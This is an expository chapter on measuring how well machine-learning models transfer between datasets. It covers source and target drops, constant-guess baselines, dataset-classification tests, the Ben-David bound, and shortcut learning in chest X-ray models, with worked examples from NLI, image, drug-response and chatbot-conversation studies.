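Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, give names to the two ways of measuring a drop. The source drop is the source baseline minus the cross-dataset score, and the target drop is the target baseline minus the cross-dataset score. It follows that

source drop = target drop + (source baseline − target baseline).

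If the target dataset is harder than the source, the source drop includes the difference in difficulty as well as any loss from training on a different dataset.

In language inference, for example, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, tested six models on three datasets for this task. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing, and its annotators received nearly the same instructions as SNLI's. SICK has only 9,840 pairs, which its builders generated automatically, so the researchers used it only for testing.

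Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average across all the cross-dataset tests. SICK accounts for 18 of those 30 tests, and the average drop was 29.9 points on SICK but 17.2 between SNLI and MultiNLI. The best model overall was BERT, a language model that learns from a large body of general text before it is trained on the task. Its accuracies were:

| Source ↓ / Target → | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
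| SNLI | **90.4** | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | **84.0** | 55.0 |

BERT's source drop is 90.4 − 75.5 = 14.9 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, but only 84.0 − 80.4 = 3.6 from MultiNLI to SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis infer from this difference that training on several genres helps. However, the target drop, which compares BERT trained on the other dataset with BERT trained on the target, is larger from MultiNLI to SNLI (90.4 − 80.4 = 10.0 points) than from SNLI to MultiNLI (84.0 − 75.5 = 8.5).

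Changing the baseline therefore reverses which transfer looks worse. BERT's 1.5-point gap in target drop is small enough to arise by chance in a single run, but the same reversal occurs for all six models. For the other five, the target drop from MultiNLI to SNLI is larger by 3.5 to 4.9 points. Training on several genres may still help, but these four cells are not good evidence that it does.

The two source drops add up to 18.5 points, and so do the two target drops. The totals always match when each dataset is used as a source as often as it is used as a target, so the average fall from 53.4 to 27.5 in the car matrix is the same under either baseline. The choice of baseline matters when someone reports a single cell, row or column.

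Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, and prefer the target drop if only one is available. They measured more than 14,000 shifts across seven language tasks and concluded that a large source drop often occurs because the target dataset is harder. In five of the tasks, the difference between the two baselines explained 75% to 96% of the variance in source drops for fine-tuned models (those trained further on examples of the task).

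In the other two tasks, it explained only 34% and 27%. These tasks had the largest average drops and were the only ones that combined separately built datasets. Each of the other five divided a single collection into parts, such as the genres within MultiNLI. The conclusion about harder targets may therefore be weaker for comparisons in a cross-dataset matrix.

If someone has read that a model scores 90% and wants to know how much worse it will do on another dataset, they need the source drop. If they want to know how much they would gain by labelling training examples from the target, they need the target drop. The target drop also removes much of the effect of difficulty, so it is better for diagnosis.

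The target baseline requires enough labelled target examples to train a model, which SICK didn't have. Shortcuts and leaked examples can also inflate it, as they can the source baseline.

### Checking the score of a constant guess

A low cross-dataset score should also be compared with the score of a rule that ignores the input and always gives the same answer. In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other test sets. A rule that always gave the most common answer in the validation data scored 32.8% on SNLI and averaged 47.1% on the other test sets, which is a gain of 14.3 points by the usual calculation.

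Answering "neutral" every time scored 56.8% on SICK, and BERT scored 56.4%. BERT also failed to beat a constant guess on four of the other 13 test sets. The 56.8% baseline changes how to read the SICK results from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, whose two BERT models scored 56.9% and 55.0%, about the same as a constant guess.

BERT's accuracy falls from 90.4% to 56.9% on SICK, which is close to what it would score by always guessing the same label, so the result is no evidence that it kept any of its ability. The models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI both score near this baseline, so the SICK column can't show which dataset is the better source. SICK's narrower definition of contradiction may partly explain the low scores. Metrics that treat the classes equally could still reveal some ability that accuracy misses.

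### Four summary measures

The models' full matrices become hard to compare when there are many models and datasets. In their drug response benchmark, Partin and colleagues use four measures, from the full matrix down to one number per source. As before, g[s,t] is the mean R² for source s and target t.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| G | The full matrix of g[s,t] | Which drugs or cell lines the errors come from |
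| Gₐ | Mean of g[s,t] over all targets except s | Which targets failed, and the source baseline |
| Gₙ | g[s,t] / g[s,s] | The size of the score itself, and the target baseline |
| Gₙₐ | Mean of Gₙ over all targets except s | Which targets failed, the size of the scores, and the target baselines |

A very low score on one target can dominate Gₐ because R² has no lower limit. UNO, a neural network in the benchmark, scored −1.41 on the dataset CTRPv2 after training on the much smaller gCSI. UNO would have to average 0.47 on the other three targets to bring its Gₐ for gCSI up to zero.

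Gₙ and Gₙₐ can make a weak model look good. Suppose one model scores 0.80 on its source and 0.56 on a target, while another scores 0.40 and 0.32. Gₙ is 0.70 for the first model and 0.80 for the second, although the first is better on both datasets. When the cross-dataset score is negative, a weak in-dataset score instead lowers Gₙ. Gₙₐ is also another form of percent drop, which equals 1 − Gₙₐ. For the ImageNet classifier that looked for people, Gₙₐ would be about 1.6.

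Partin and colleagues warn about this, but their example doesn't quite support the warning. They say tCNNS, a model trained on the dataset GDSCv1, has a misleading Gₙₐ of 0.86 because it scored only 0.57 on GDSCv1 itself. Multiplying the two numbers gives a Gₐ of 0.49, well above the 0.34 for LGBM, a decision-tree model that they describe as generalising relatively well from the same dataset. Either tCNNS did transfer well from GDSCv1 or one of the published numbers is wrong. Checking Gₐ alongside Gₙₐ reveals this kind of problem.

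For most purposes, Gₐ and the two baselines are enough to summarise a row. The full matrix shows which target caused a low average. Sources are best compared on the targets they share.

### When transfer works better in one direction

Transfer is asymmetric when training on A and testing on B gives a different result from training on B and testing on A. Some difference is normal because the two tests use different examples. The difference is more informative if it remains after allowing for the difficulty of each test.

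The asymmetry between two datasets sometimes disappears when scores are compared with the target baseline instead of the source baseline. With neural features, Tommasi and colleagues' classifier trained on ImageNet recognised about 65% of ImageNet objects and 64% of Caltech-256 objects, while the one trained on Caltech-256 fell from 73% on its own dataset to about 56% on ImageNet. They suggest that the neural features may be partly responsible, because the network had learned them from ImageNet pictures. But against the target baselines, both directions lose about 9 points, from 73% to 64% on Caltech-256 and from 65% to 56% on ImageNet. Caltech-256 was the easier test, which is enough to explain the difference in source drops.

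In other cases the asymmetry is real. UNO scored 0.44 when trained on CTRPv2 and tested on gCSI, but −1.41 when trained on gCSI and tested on CTRPv2. Partin and colleagues report in-dataset scores of 0.77 for gCSI and 0.84 for CTRPv2, so the two tests are about equally hard for a model trained on data from the same dataset. The target drop is 0.33 from CTRPv2 to gCSI and 2.25 from gCSI to CTRPv2.

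Drug coverage is a plausible explanation. CTRPv2 includes about 75% of gCSI's drugs, while gCSI includes only about 2% of CTRPv2's. A model trained on CTRPv2 has therefore seen most of the drugs when it is tested on gCSI, but almost all the drugs are new to a model trained on gCSI and tested on CTRPv2. Across all pairs of different datasets, the rank correlation between drug coverage and UNO's score was 0.95. Neither this correlation nor the matrix can separate the effect of coverage from that of dataset size.

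A study of detectors for AI-written text shows how hard it can be to explain an asymmetry. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, trained four standard classifiers on measurable features of writing, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They used two datasets from public competitions. PAN CLEF has about 24,000 training texts, made up of essays, news and fiction. COLING has about 611,000, from many more kinds of writing and more AI models. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

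| Classifier | PAN → PAN | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Mean | 96.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 79.9 |

Detectors trained on PAN CLEF lose 22.6 points on average when tested on COLING. Those trained on COLING gain 2.1 points on PAN CLEF. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. COLING's variety may produce detectors that generalise better, or COLING may be a harder test.

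The target drops fit the second explanation better. On COLING, detectors trained on PAN CLEF score only 4.0 points below those trained on COLING itself. On PAN CLEF, detectors trained on COLING score 16.5 points below those trained on PAN CLEF. If variety had taught the COLING detectors to recognise AI writing in general, they should have come closer to the 96.4 possible on PAN CLEF, especially since they had about 26 times as many training texts.

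But labelling every text as AI does almost as well as most of these detectors. About 64% of the PAN CLEF texts are AI-written, so this gives an F1 of about 78. On COLING, where the share is about 63%, it gives about 77. Even the detectors trained and tested on COLING average only 77.8. The random forest, which had the highest F1 of the four there, wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts (2,753 of 3,720).

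The small target drop on COLING therefore doesn't show that detectors trained on PAN CLEF transfer well, because they could hardly fall far below a baseline that is no better than guessing. COLING is a hard test for these features, but the scores are little evidence of whether varied training data helps. To find out, researchers could train detectors on equally large samples of COLING, some with many kinds of writing and some with few, and compare them on PAN CLEF. They should use AUC because a constant guess always scores 0.5 on it.

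### Patterns and possible causes

Most patterns in a matrix have more than one possible cause. The table is for cases where the researchers have already ruled out coding errors and the differences are larger than the noise.

| Pattern | Compatible causes |
|---|---|
| Cross-dataset score is below both baselines | Unfamiliar inputs, a shortcut in the source, or different label definitions |
| Cross-dataset score is below the source baseline but not the target baseline | A harder target, noisy target labels, or a weak target baseline because of too little training data |
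| Cross-dataset score is below the target baseline but not the source baseline | An easier target that conceals a real loss, or a target baseline raised by shortcuts or leakage |
| Cross-dataset score is above both baselines | An easier target together with a larger or more varied source, or examples shared between the datasets |
| A whole column is low, including the diagonal | A hard target, noisy labels, or few positive cases if the metric depends on their share |
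| A column is low except on the diagonal | Unusual inputs or label definitions in the target, or a shortcut that only works there |
| A row is low except on the diagonal | A small or narrow source, a shortcut in the source, or leakage in its own test set |
| Transfer is worse in one direction, measured by target drop | One dataset covers more of the other's inputs, the sources differ in size, or one target baseline is inflated or close to a constant guess |
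| Cross-dataset score is close to that of a constant guess | Failed transfer from any cause, a badly placed cut-off, or a task too hard for this kind of model |

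## Testing how far two datasets differ in collection, style and structure

When a model scores below both baselines on a new dataset, one possible cause is that the inputs differ. An easy way to check is to mix examples from the two datasets and train a classifier to predict which dataset each came from, which requires no task labels. If the classifier does much better than chance on held-out examples, the datasets have signatures, which are regularities that reveal an example's source. If it does no better than chance, the test has found no difference, though a stronger classifier might.

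### Naming the dataset an image came from

Torralba and Efros introduced this test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets, trained a linear classifier on simple image features, and tested it on 300 other images from each dataset. The best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest training size. It tended to confuse similar datasets, mixing up those of whole scenes with each other and Caltech-101 with Caltech-256.

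Subject matter could explain this result, since some of the datasets contain mostly city streets and others mostly countryside. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped out of five of the datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car.

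Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated this test with three much larger and more varied collections. YFCC has 100 million photos from Flickr, CC has 12 million captioned images from the web, and DataComp has a billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After training on a million images from each, a neural network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with a machine-learning background averaged 45.4%, even though they could browse the labelled training images without a time limit.

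Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a pool of six, and accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It fell below 80% only in the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which were both built from Common Crawl. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset but had to guess between these two would score 66.7%, close to the four actual results. The test therefore seems to give low scores, as it should, when datasets share an origin.

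A large network might also score well by memorising its training images. To see what memorisation would look like, Liu and He drew three fake "datasets" at random from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. With 10,000 images per set, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only about 33%, or chance, on held-out ones. This control is worth running whenever the test is used, because held-out accuracy above chance on the fake datasets means the researchers' own processing has introduced a difference, such as a different file format for each set.

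The six datasets have no shared labels, so Liu and He could not build an ordinary train/test matrix. Instead they trained a model on each dataset to match altered versions of the same image, and scored it on every dataset by its loss, where lower is better. The loss averaged 1.76 for models tested on their own dataset and 2.10 for models tested on the others, and every dataset's lowest loss came from its own model. LAION and DataComp, the two datasets that were hardest to tell apart, also transferred best to each other. On LAION, the model trained on DataComp had a loss of 1.80, almost as good as the 1.78 of LAION's own model, while the one trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.76.

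### How image size gives a dataset away

A classifier could do well on this test using only details a person would not notice in the pictures. Liu and He tried to rule this out by blurring the images, adding noise, distorting the colours or lowering the resolution before training. Accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%, so they concluded that the classifier uses more than low-level traces.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these checks missed an important trace left by resizing. Images in the three collections have different original sizes, and resizing them all to 224 × 224 pixels leaves marks that depend on the original size. To test this, they gave trained classifiers computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures were 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the classifiers assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp.

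They then shrank every image to 112 × 112 before enlarging it to 224 × 224, which weakens the marks. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, which is still twice the chance level. The loss of fine detail may have caused some of this fall. Liu and He had already reduced images to 64 × 64 and still reached 78.4%, although with 100 times as many training images.

Saleknia and Sabokrou believe that little of the remaining difference is in the images' content. They converted each image into a feature vector using DINOv2, a network trained to give similar vectors to different crops of the same picture, and sorted the vectors into three clusters without using the dataset names. The clusters matched the datasets for only 47% of the images.

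This is weaker evidence than it looks, because clustering picks out the largest differences between images, perhaps portraits versus landscapes, and those may not be the differences that separate the datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions reached 67%, but the descriptions may retain traces of image size, so that figure isn't a clean measure of content either. Image size clearly contributes a lot to the 84.7%, but the experiments don't show how much content contributes.

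### The Ben-David bound

It seems natural that a model should transfer well between datasets that are hard to tell apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, made this idea precise for yes/no classification. Leaving out a term for finite samples, their bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of a model h on the source and target. The divergence d(S,T) compares the inputs. Take any two models of the same kind, h and h′, and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any such pair can produce:

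d(S,T) = 2 max |P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′)|.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that a single model can have on the two datasets. The model that achieves it is called the best joint model, h*, so λ = ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

The proof takes three steps. If h is wrong about a target example, then either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree, so

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).

The rate at which the models disagree is at most ½ d higher on the target than on the source, by the definition of d. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Putting these together gives the bound.

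Researchers can estimate d, the divergence between two datasets' inputs, without task labels, but they need labels to estimate λ, the lowest total error a single model can achieve across both datasets. Suppose two datasets have identical inputs but conflicting labels on 15% of them. Then d is 0, but λ is at least 0.15, because any model must get each of those inputs wrong on one dataset or the other. A dataset classifier that sees only the inputs would find no difference, so a low divergence can't rule out concept shift.

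The usual estimate of the divergence is the proxy A-distance,

d̂ = 2(1 − 2ε),

where ε is the error of a classifier that separates equal numbers of source and target examples. At 50% error, which is pure guessing, the distance is 0. At 5% error it is 2(1 − 0.10) = 1.8, and with no errors it reaches its maximum of 2. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), the researchers train the classifier on one part of the mixed data and measure ε on the rest. Measuring it on the training examples would make the distance too large.

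### Why the bound cannot predict a drop

Suppose a model has a 5% error on its source dataset, and a classifier separates source from target with 5% error. The classifier's error corresponds to a distance of 1.8, which makes the bound 0.05 + 0.90 + λ, so the target error is at most 95% plus λ. Because this only limits the worst case, it is consistent with a model that transfers perfectly and with one that is wrong nine times out of ten.

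Even this figure is too low as a bound, because the proxy distance tends to underestimate d. The trained classifier may not be the best possible one, and d also covers differences that show up only when two models are compared. Ben-David and colleagues found that classifiers trained on product reviews had higher target errors when the source was more distant, but they warn against reading the bound as an estimate of the error.

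An experiment by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, shows how far distance and error can come apart. They trained a model to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. They did this with three ways of turning words into numbers:

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|
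| Original features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random mixtures of the features | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Mixing three million features at random into 200 numbers made the two kinds of text hard to separate, but it also destroyed much of the information needed to label the words. The distance between the two kinds of text doesn't reflect this loss, but the bound does, because it includes the source error, which also rose. Structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur alongside others that are common in both kinds of text, gave nearly the same distance as random mixing but less than half the error.

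Later results are mixed. *UDALM* (2021), a paper on adapting language models to new kinds of text, reports no correlation between the proxy distance and performance on the target data. The method with the lowest target error barely reduced the distance, while a method designed to reduce it succeeded but performed worse on the task.

Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of text by comparing how often each word occurs in them. In the two tasks that combined separately built datasets, the rank correlation between this distance and the target drop was 0.73 and 0.54 for fine-tuned models. In the other five tasks, it was between 0.02 and 0.38. The correlation with the source drop, which also depends on how hard each test is, was lower in all seven tasks.

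### Predicting transfer between conversation datasets

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (October 2026) found a stronger relationship. They studied seven collections of English conversations between people and chatbots. Two were releases of WildChat, which records people using free chatbots. LMSYS and Arena came mainly from a website for comparing models, ShareChat and ShareGPT from conversations users had chosen to share, and HH-RLHF from paid crowdworkers.

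Suh and Chang removed duplicates, hid the chatbots' replies, and trained a linear classifier on a language model's numerical representation of each conversation. The classifier identified the correct dataset 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. It correctly classified 86% of the HH-RLHF conversations but only 26% of those from the larger WildChat release, which it often confused with the smaller one.

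They then trained a user model on each dataset. A user model writes the human side of a conversation, so that developers can test chatbots without recruiting people. Suh and Chang measured each model's perplexity on every dataset. Perplexity is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what the real users wrote. On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest perplexity.

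The transfer gap for each of the 21 pairs of datasets is the average of the two target drops, measured in log perplexity. The correlation between this gap and the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate the pair was 0.80 for user models built on Llama and 0.86 for those built on Qwen. Training a linear classifier takes far less compute than training a user model, so it seems to be an efficient way to predict how well a model will transfer.

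Much of the correlation comes from the extremes, however. The two WildChat releases are the hardest pair to separate, at 63% accuracy, and have the smallest transfer gap. HH-RLHF can be separated from every other dataset with at least 95% accuracy, and its gaps are among the largest. For ten of the 14 pairs in between, the paper gives both the classifier's accuracy and the Qwen models' perplexities. Across those ten, the correlation works out at only about 0.2. For example, the smaller WildChat release and ShareGPT are easier to separate than LMSYS and Arena (86% accuracy against 77%), but have a smaller transfer gap (0.05 against 0.10).

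The ten pairs cover a narrow range of accuracies, which lowers any correlation. Still, the classifier seems better at identifying an unusually close or distant dataset than at choosing among several ordinary ones.

The user models also reproduced some of the differences between their datasets. Suh and Chang gave pairs of user models the same goals and the same chatbot to talk to. A classifier trained only on real conversations correctly identified a user model's training dataset 59% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of dataset also affected chatbots' test scores. One chatbot solved 9.6% of a set of maths problems with a user model trained on the smaller WildChat release, and 26.8% with one trained on ShareChat.

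### Finding out what differs

A classifier's accuracy shows that two datasets differ but not how. The simplest next step is to look at the examples the classifier is most confident about, which is how Torralba and Efros noticed the racing cars. Researchers can then remove one property at a time from the data, or train the classifier on one property alone, and see how the accuracy changes.

A good first test of capture conditions is to train a classifier only on each file's width, height, format and degree of compression. If the classifier can tell the datasets apart, the images should all go through the same pipeline before anyone draws conclusions about their content. Cropping the images to the object, as in the car test, then shows whether the difference lies only in the surroundings.

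Datasets can also differ in the keywords used to collect them. Offensive posts make up less than 3% of social media content, so people who build hate speech datasets search for them. According to Yin and Zubiaga, one well-known dataset started from common slurs and terms for minorities, another from an online dictionary of hateful words, and a third combined neutral and hostile keywords with posts by known offenders and their likely victims. When two datasets were built with similar search terms, models trained on either one did well on the other.

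Researchers can check for this by finding the search terms in each dataset's documentation and counting how many examples with each label contain them. They can then score the model separately on target examples that contain the source's search terms and on those that don't. If it does well only on examples that contain them, it probably learned little about hate speech beyond those terms.

Writing style can differ between datasets because a few people wrote most of the examples. In the tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither, discussed earlier, two users wrote 65% of the hateful posts. Counting posts per author takes minutes and should come before any training. If a few authors dominate, researchers should split the data by author, as Arango and colleagues did. If author names are missing, groups of very similar posts can give a rough idea of which posts share an author.

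Topic can become tangled up with the label in the same way. In those tweets, "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with hate speech. The measure behind this finding is pointwise mutual information,

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))],

where w is a word and c a label. It is positive when the word and label occur together more often than they would by chance. Replacing the label with the name of the dataset gives a list of the words that most distinguish one dataset from another. Very rare words can get high values by accident, so it is best to set a minimum count.

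A stricter test for topic is to match the datasets and check whether the classifier can still tell them apart. Suh and Chang sorted conversations from three datasets by subject, by what the user wanted, and by how later messages followed from earlier ones, then selected subsets with the same proportions of each category and similar lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and stayed between 75% and 83%, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in these broad categories therefore explained little of the classifier's ability to tell the datasets apart, although finer differences in topic could remain within each category.

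Length and format are easy to test on their own. On three of the conversation datasets, a classifier given only the number of turns and words identified the source dataset with 38.8% accuracy, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, while one given the users' text reached 72.5%. Some of the datasets contained artificial markers, such as placeholders for people's names. Leaving these in raised the accuracy to 78.7%, and including the chatbots' replies raised it to 94.2%. Without removing the markers and replies, the test would have measured mainly which chatbots people had used.

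### Testing the choice of negatives

Two datasets can have very similar positive examples and still differ in what they offer as negatives. Torralba and Efros tested this for object detection. They trained a detector on each dataset and tested it twice. Both tests used positives from that dataset, but the first took its negatives from the same dataset and the second from all six datasets combined. The number of negatives was the same, so the score expected from guessing did not change. The results for cars, in average precision, were:

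| Dataset | Own negatives | Negatives from all six | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6 | 53.8 | −13.8 |
| LabelMe | 62.4 | 51.3 | −11.1 |
| PASCAL VOC | 56.3 | 47.1 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet | 60.5 | 65.2 | +4.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
| MSRC | 74.5 | 70.0 | −4.5 |

The car detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL VOC lost between 9 and 14 points, and the results for detecting people were similar. Because the positives stayed the same, these losses must come from the negatives. The detectors were mistaking things that rarely or never appeared in their own datasets for cars.

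Torralba and Efros think ImageNet held up because its negatives are varied, and Caltech-101 and MSRC because they are too easy. But many of the negatives in the second test came from a different dataset than the positives, so a detector could also have rejected some of them just because they looked unlike its own dataset. This would raise the score and hide part of the problem, so a small change in this test is weaker evidence than a large drop.

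The experiment also can't show whether a dataset has enough negatives of the right kind. If all six datasets lacked pictures of empty lakes, combining them would not reveal that a boat detector responds to water. It helps to list what usually surrounds the object and collect negatives that contain those things.

### Separable datasets can still transfer well

A classifier can tell two datasets apart by a difference that a model trained for the task doesn't use, because training the task model favours only features that help predict the label. If someone added a thin grey border to every image in dataset B, a classifier could separate A from B perfectly and the proxy distance would be 2, but the border wouldn't affect the accuracy of a car detector that ignored it. Similarly, a network may be able to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from without its diagnosis depending on the hospital.

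Researchers can then group the target examples by how strongly the dataset classifier assigns them to the source, and score the task model on each group. If the model does well on target examples that look like the source and badly on the others, unfamiliar inputs are a plausible cause of the drop. If it does equally badly on both, conflicting labels become more likely. The groups may also differ in difficulty, so researchers should calculate the target baseline for each one. To show that the model relies on a particular feature, they have to change only that feature and see whether the prediction changes.

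## Testing whether the model relies on a shortcut

A shortcut lowers a model's cross-dataset score only if the feature it uses predicts the label in the source dataset, and does so less well or in the opposite direction in the target dataset. If the feature didn't predict the label in the source, training would not favour using it. For example, a boat detector can learn to rely on water if nearly every boat in the source is on water and every other picture shows dry land. Its score can then drop on a target that includes empty lakes and boats on trailers. If boats and water go together just as closely in the target, the detector will score well there even though it relies on water.

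Researchers can check both conditions without training a model, by counting how often the feature occurs with each label in each dataset. But they need an experiment to find out whether a particular model relies on the feature.

### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, and possible pneumonia was more readily labelled as pneumonia there.

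The researchers trained the same kind of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both together. The AUCs were:

| Source ↓ / Target → | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pooled model's AUC falls from 0.931 on combined test data from NIH and Mount Sinai, where it was trained, to 0.815 on patients in Indiana. But the same model scores only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients when they are tested separately, which is about as good as a model trained only at that hospital. The higher combined score must come from comparisons between patients at different hospitals.

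Zech and colleagues ran a form of the dataset classification test by training another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test X-rays, 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. A network can therefore recognise the hospital, and the hospital predicts pneumonia in the pooled data. Recognising the hospital doesn't help with the Indiana X-rays, because all the patients there belong to the same hospital system.

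A short calculation gives the AUC of a model that ignores signs of disease and simply ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Let a be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and b the share of other cases that do. A random pneumonia case outranks a random other case if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which has probability a(1 − b). The two tie if they come from the same hospital, and ties count half, so

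AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b)/2.

Mount Sinai has 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia, so a is 0.915. It has 27,881 of the 138,648 without it, so b is 0.201. These values give an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test X-rays, where the proportions differ slightly.

The same reasoning explains the pooled model's score. About 73% of the possible pairs match a pneumonia patient from Mount Sinai with a patient without pneumonia from NIH. In another 18%, both patients are from Mount Sinai, and in 7% both are from NIH. A model that always ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and did as well as the pooled model within each hospital, would have an AUC of 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733, or about 0.93.

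This still doesn't prove that the pooled model used the hospital as a shortcut. The model trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the combined test set, although it could not have learned that pneumonia is rarer at NIH. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker. The pooled model also had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana, though with only 39 pneumonia cases there, the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled model's score seems to have dropped more because its in-dataset score was inflated than because it lost ability.

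### Changing the link between hospital and disease

Zech and colleagues tested whether the link itself matters by changing its strength. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every sample, pneumonia affected 5% of patients, and men and women equally, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each sample. The third column below follows from the formula above.

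| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC from hospital alone | In-dataset AUC | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the model scored about the same in Indiana as on its own test set. The gap between the two scores grew as the rates diverged, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia.

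The hospitals, the sample size and the overall rate of pneumonia stayed the same in this experiment, so the growing gap is best explained by the one thing the researchers varied. Running the experiment in both directions also makes it unlikely that one hospital's cases were just easier to recognise. An ordinary drop in performance between two hospitals couldn't support this causal claim, because the patients, machines and labels all differ at once.

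The evidence is stronger for inflated in-dataset scores than for worse performance in Indiana. All four unequal samples gave in-dataset AUCs whose 95% intervals lie entirely above that of the balanced sample. All four also gave lower AUCs in Indiana, but their intervals there overlap with the balanced sample's. The interval for the lowest score is 0.552 to 0.730, and the interval for the balanced sample is 0.645 to 0.819.

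Removing the clues that identify the hospital would be difficult. Some were obvious, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

A dataset from a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified all 6,254 X-rays as coming from either inpatients or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

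### COVID-19 detectors trained on separate sources

In 2020, many research groups reported near-perfect detection of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. They often took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. In the formula above, this means a = 1 and b = 0, so recognising the source is enough for an AUC of 1. Some groups compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who did not, so a model could have separated the two classes by lung size.

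DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset of this kind, with positive X-rays from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and negatives from the NIH. Models trained on it did very well on held-out images but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance also dropped a lot when models were trained on the Spanish data and tested on the first dataset, even though both classes in the Spanish data came from the same region.

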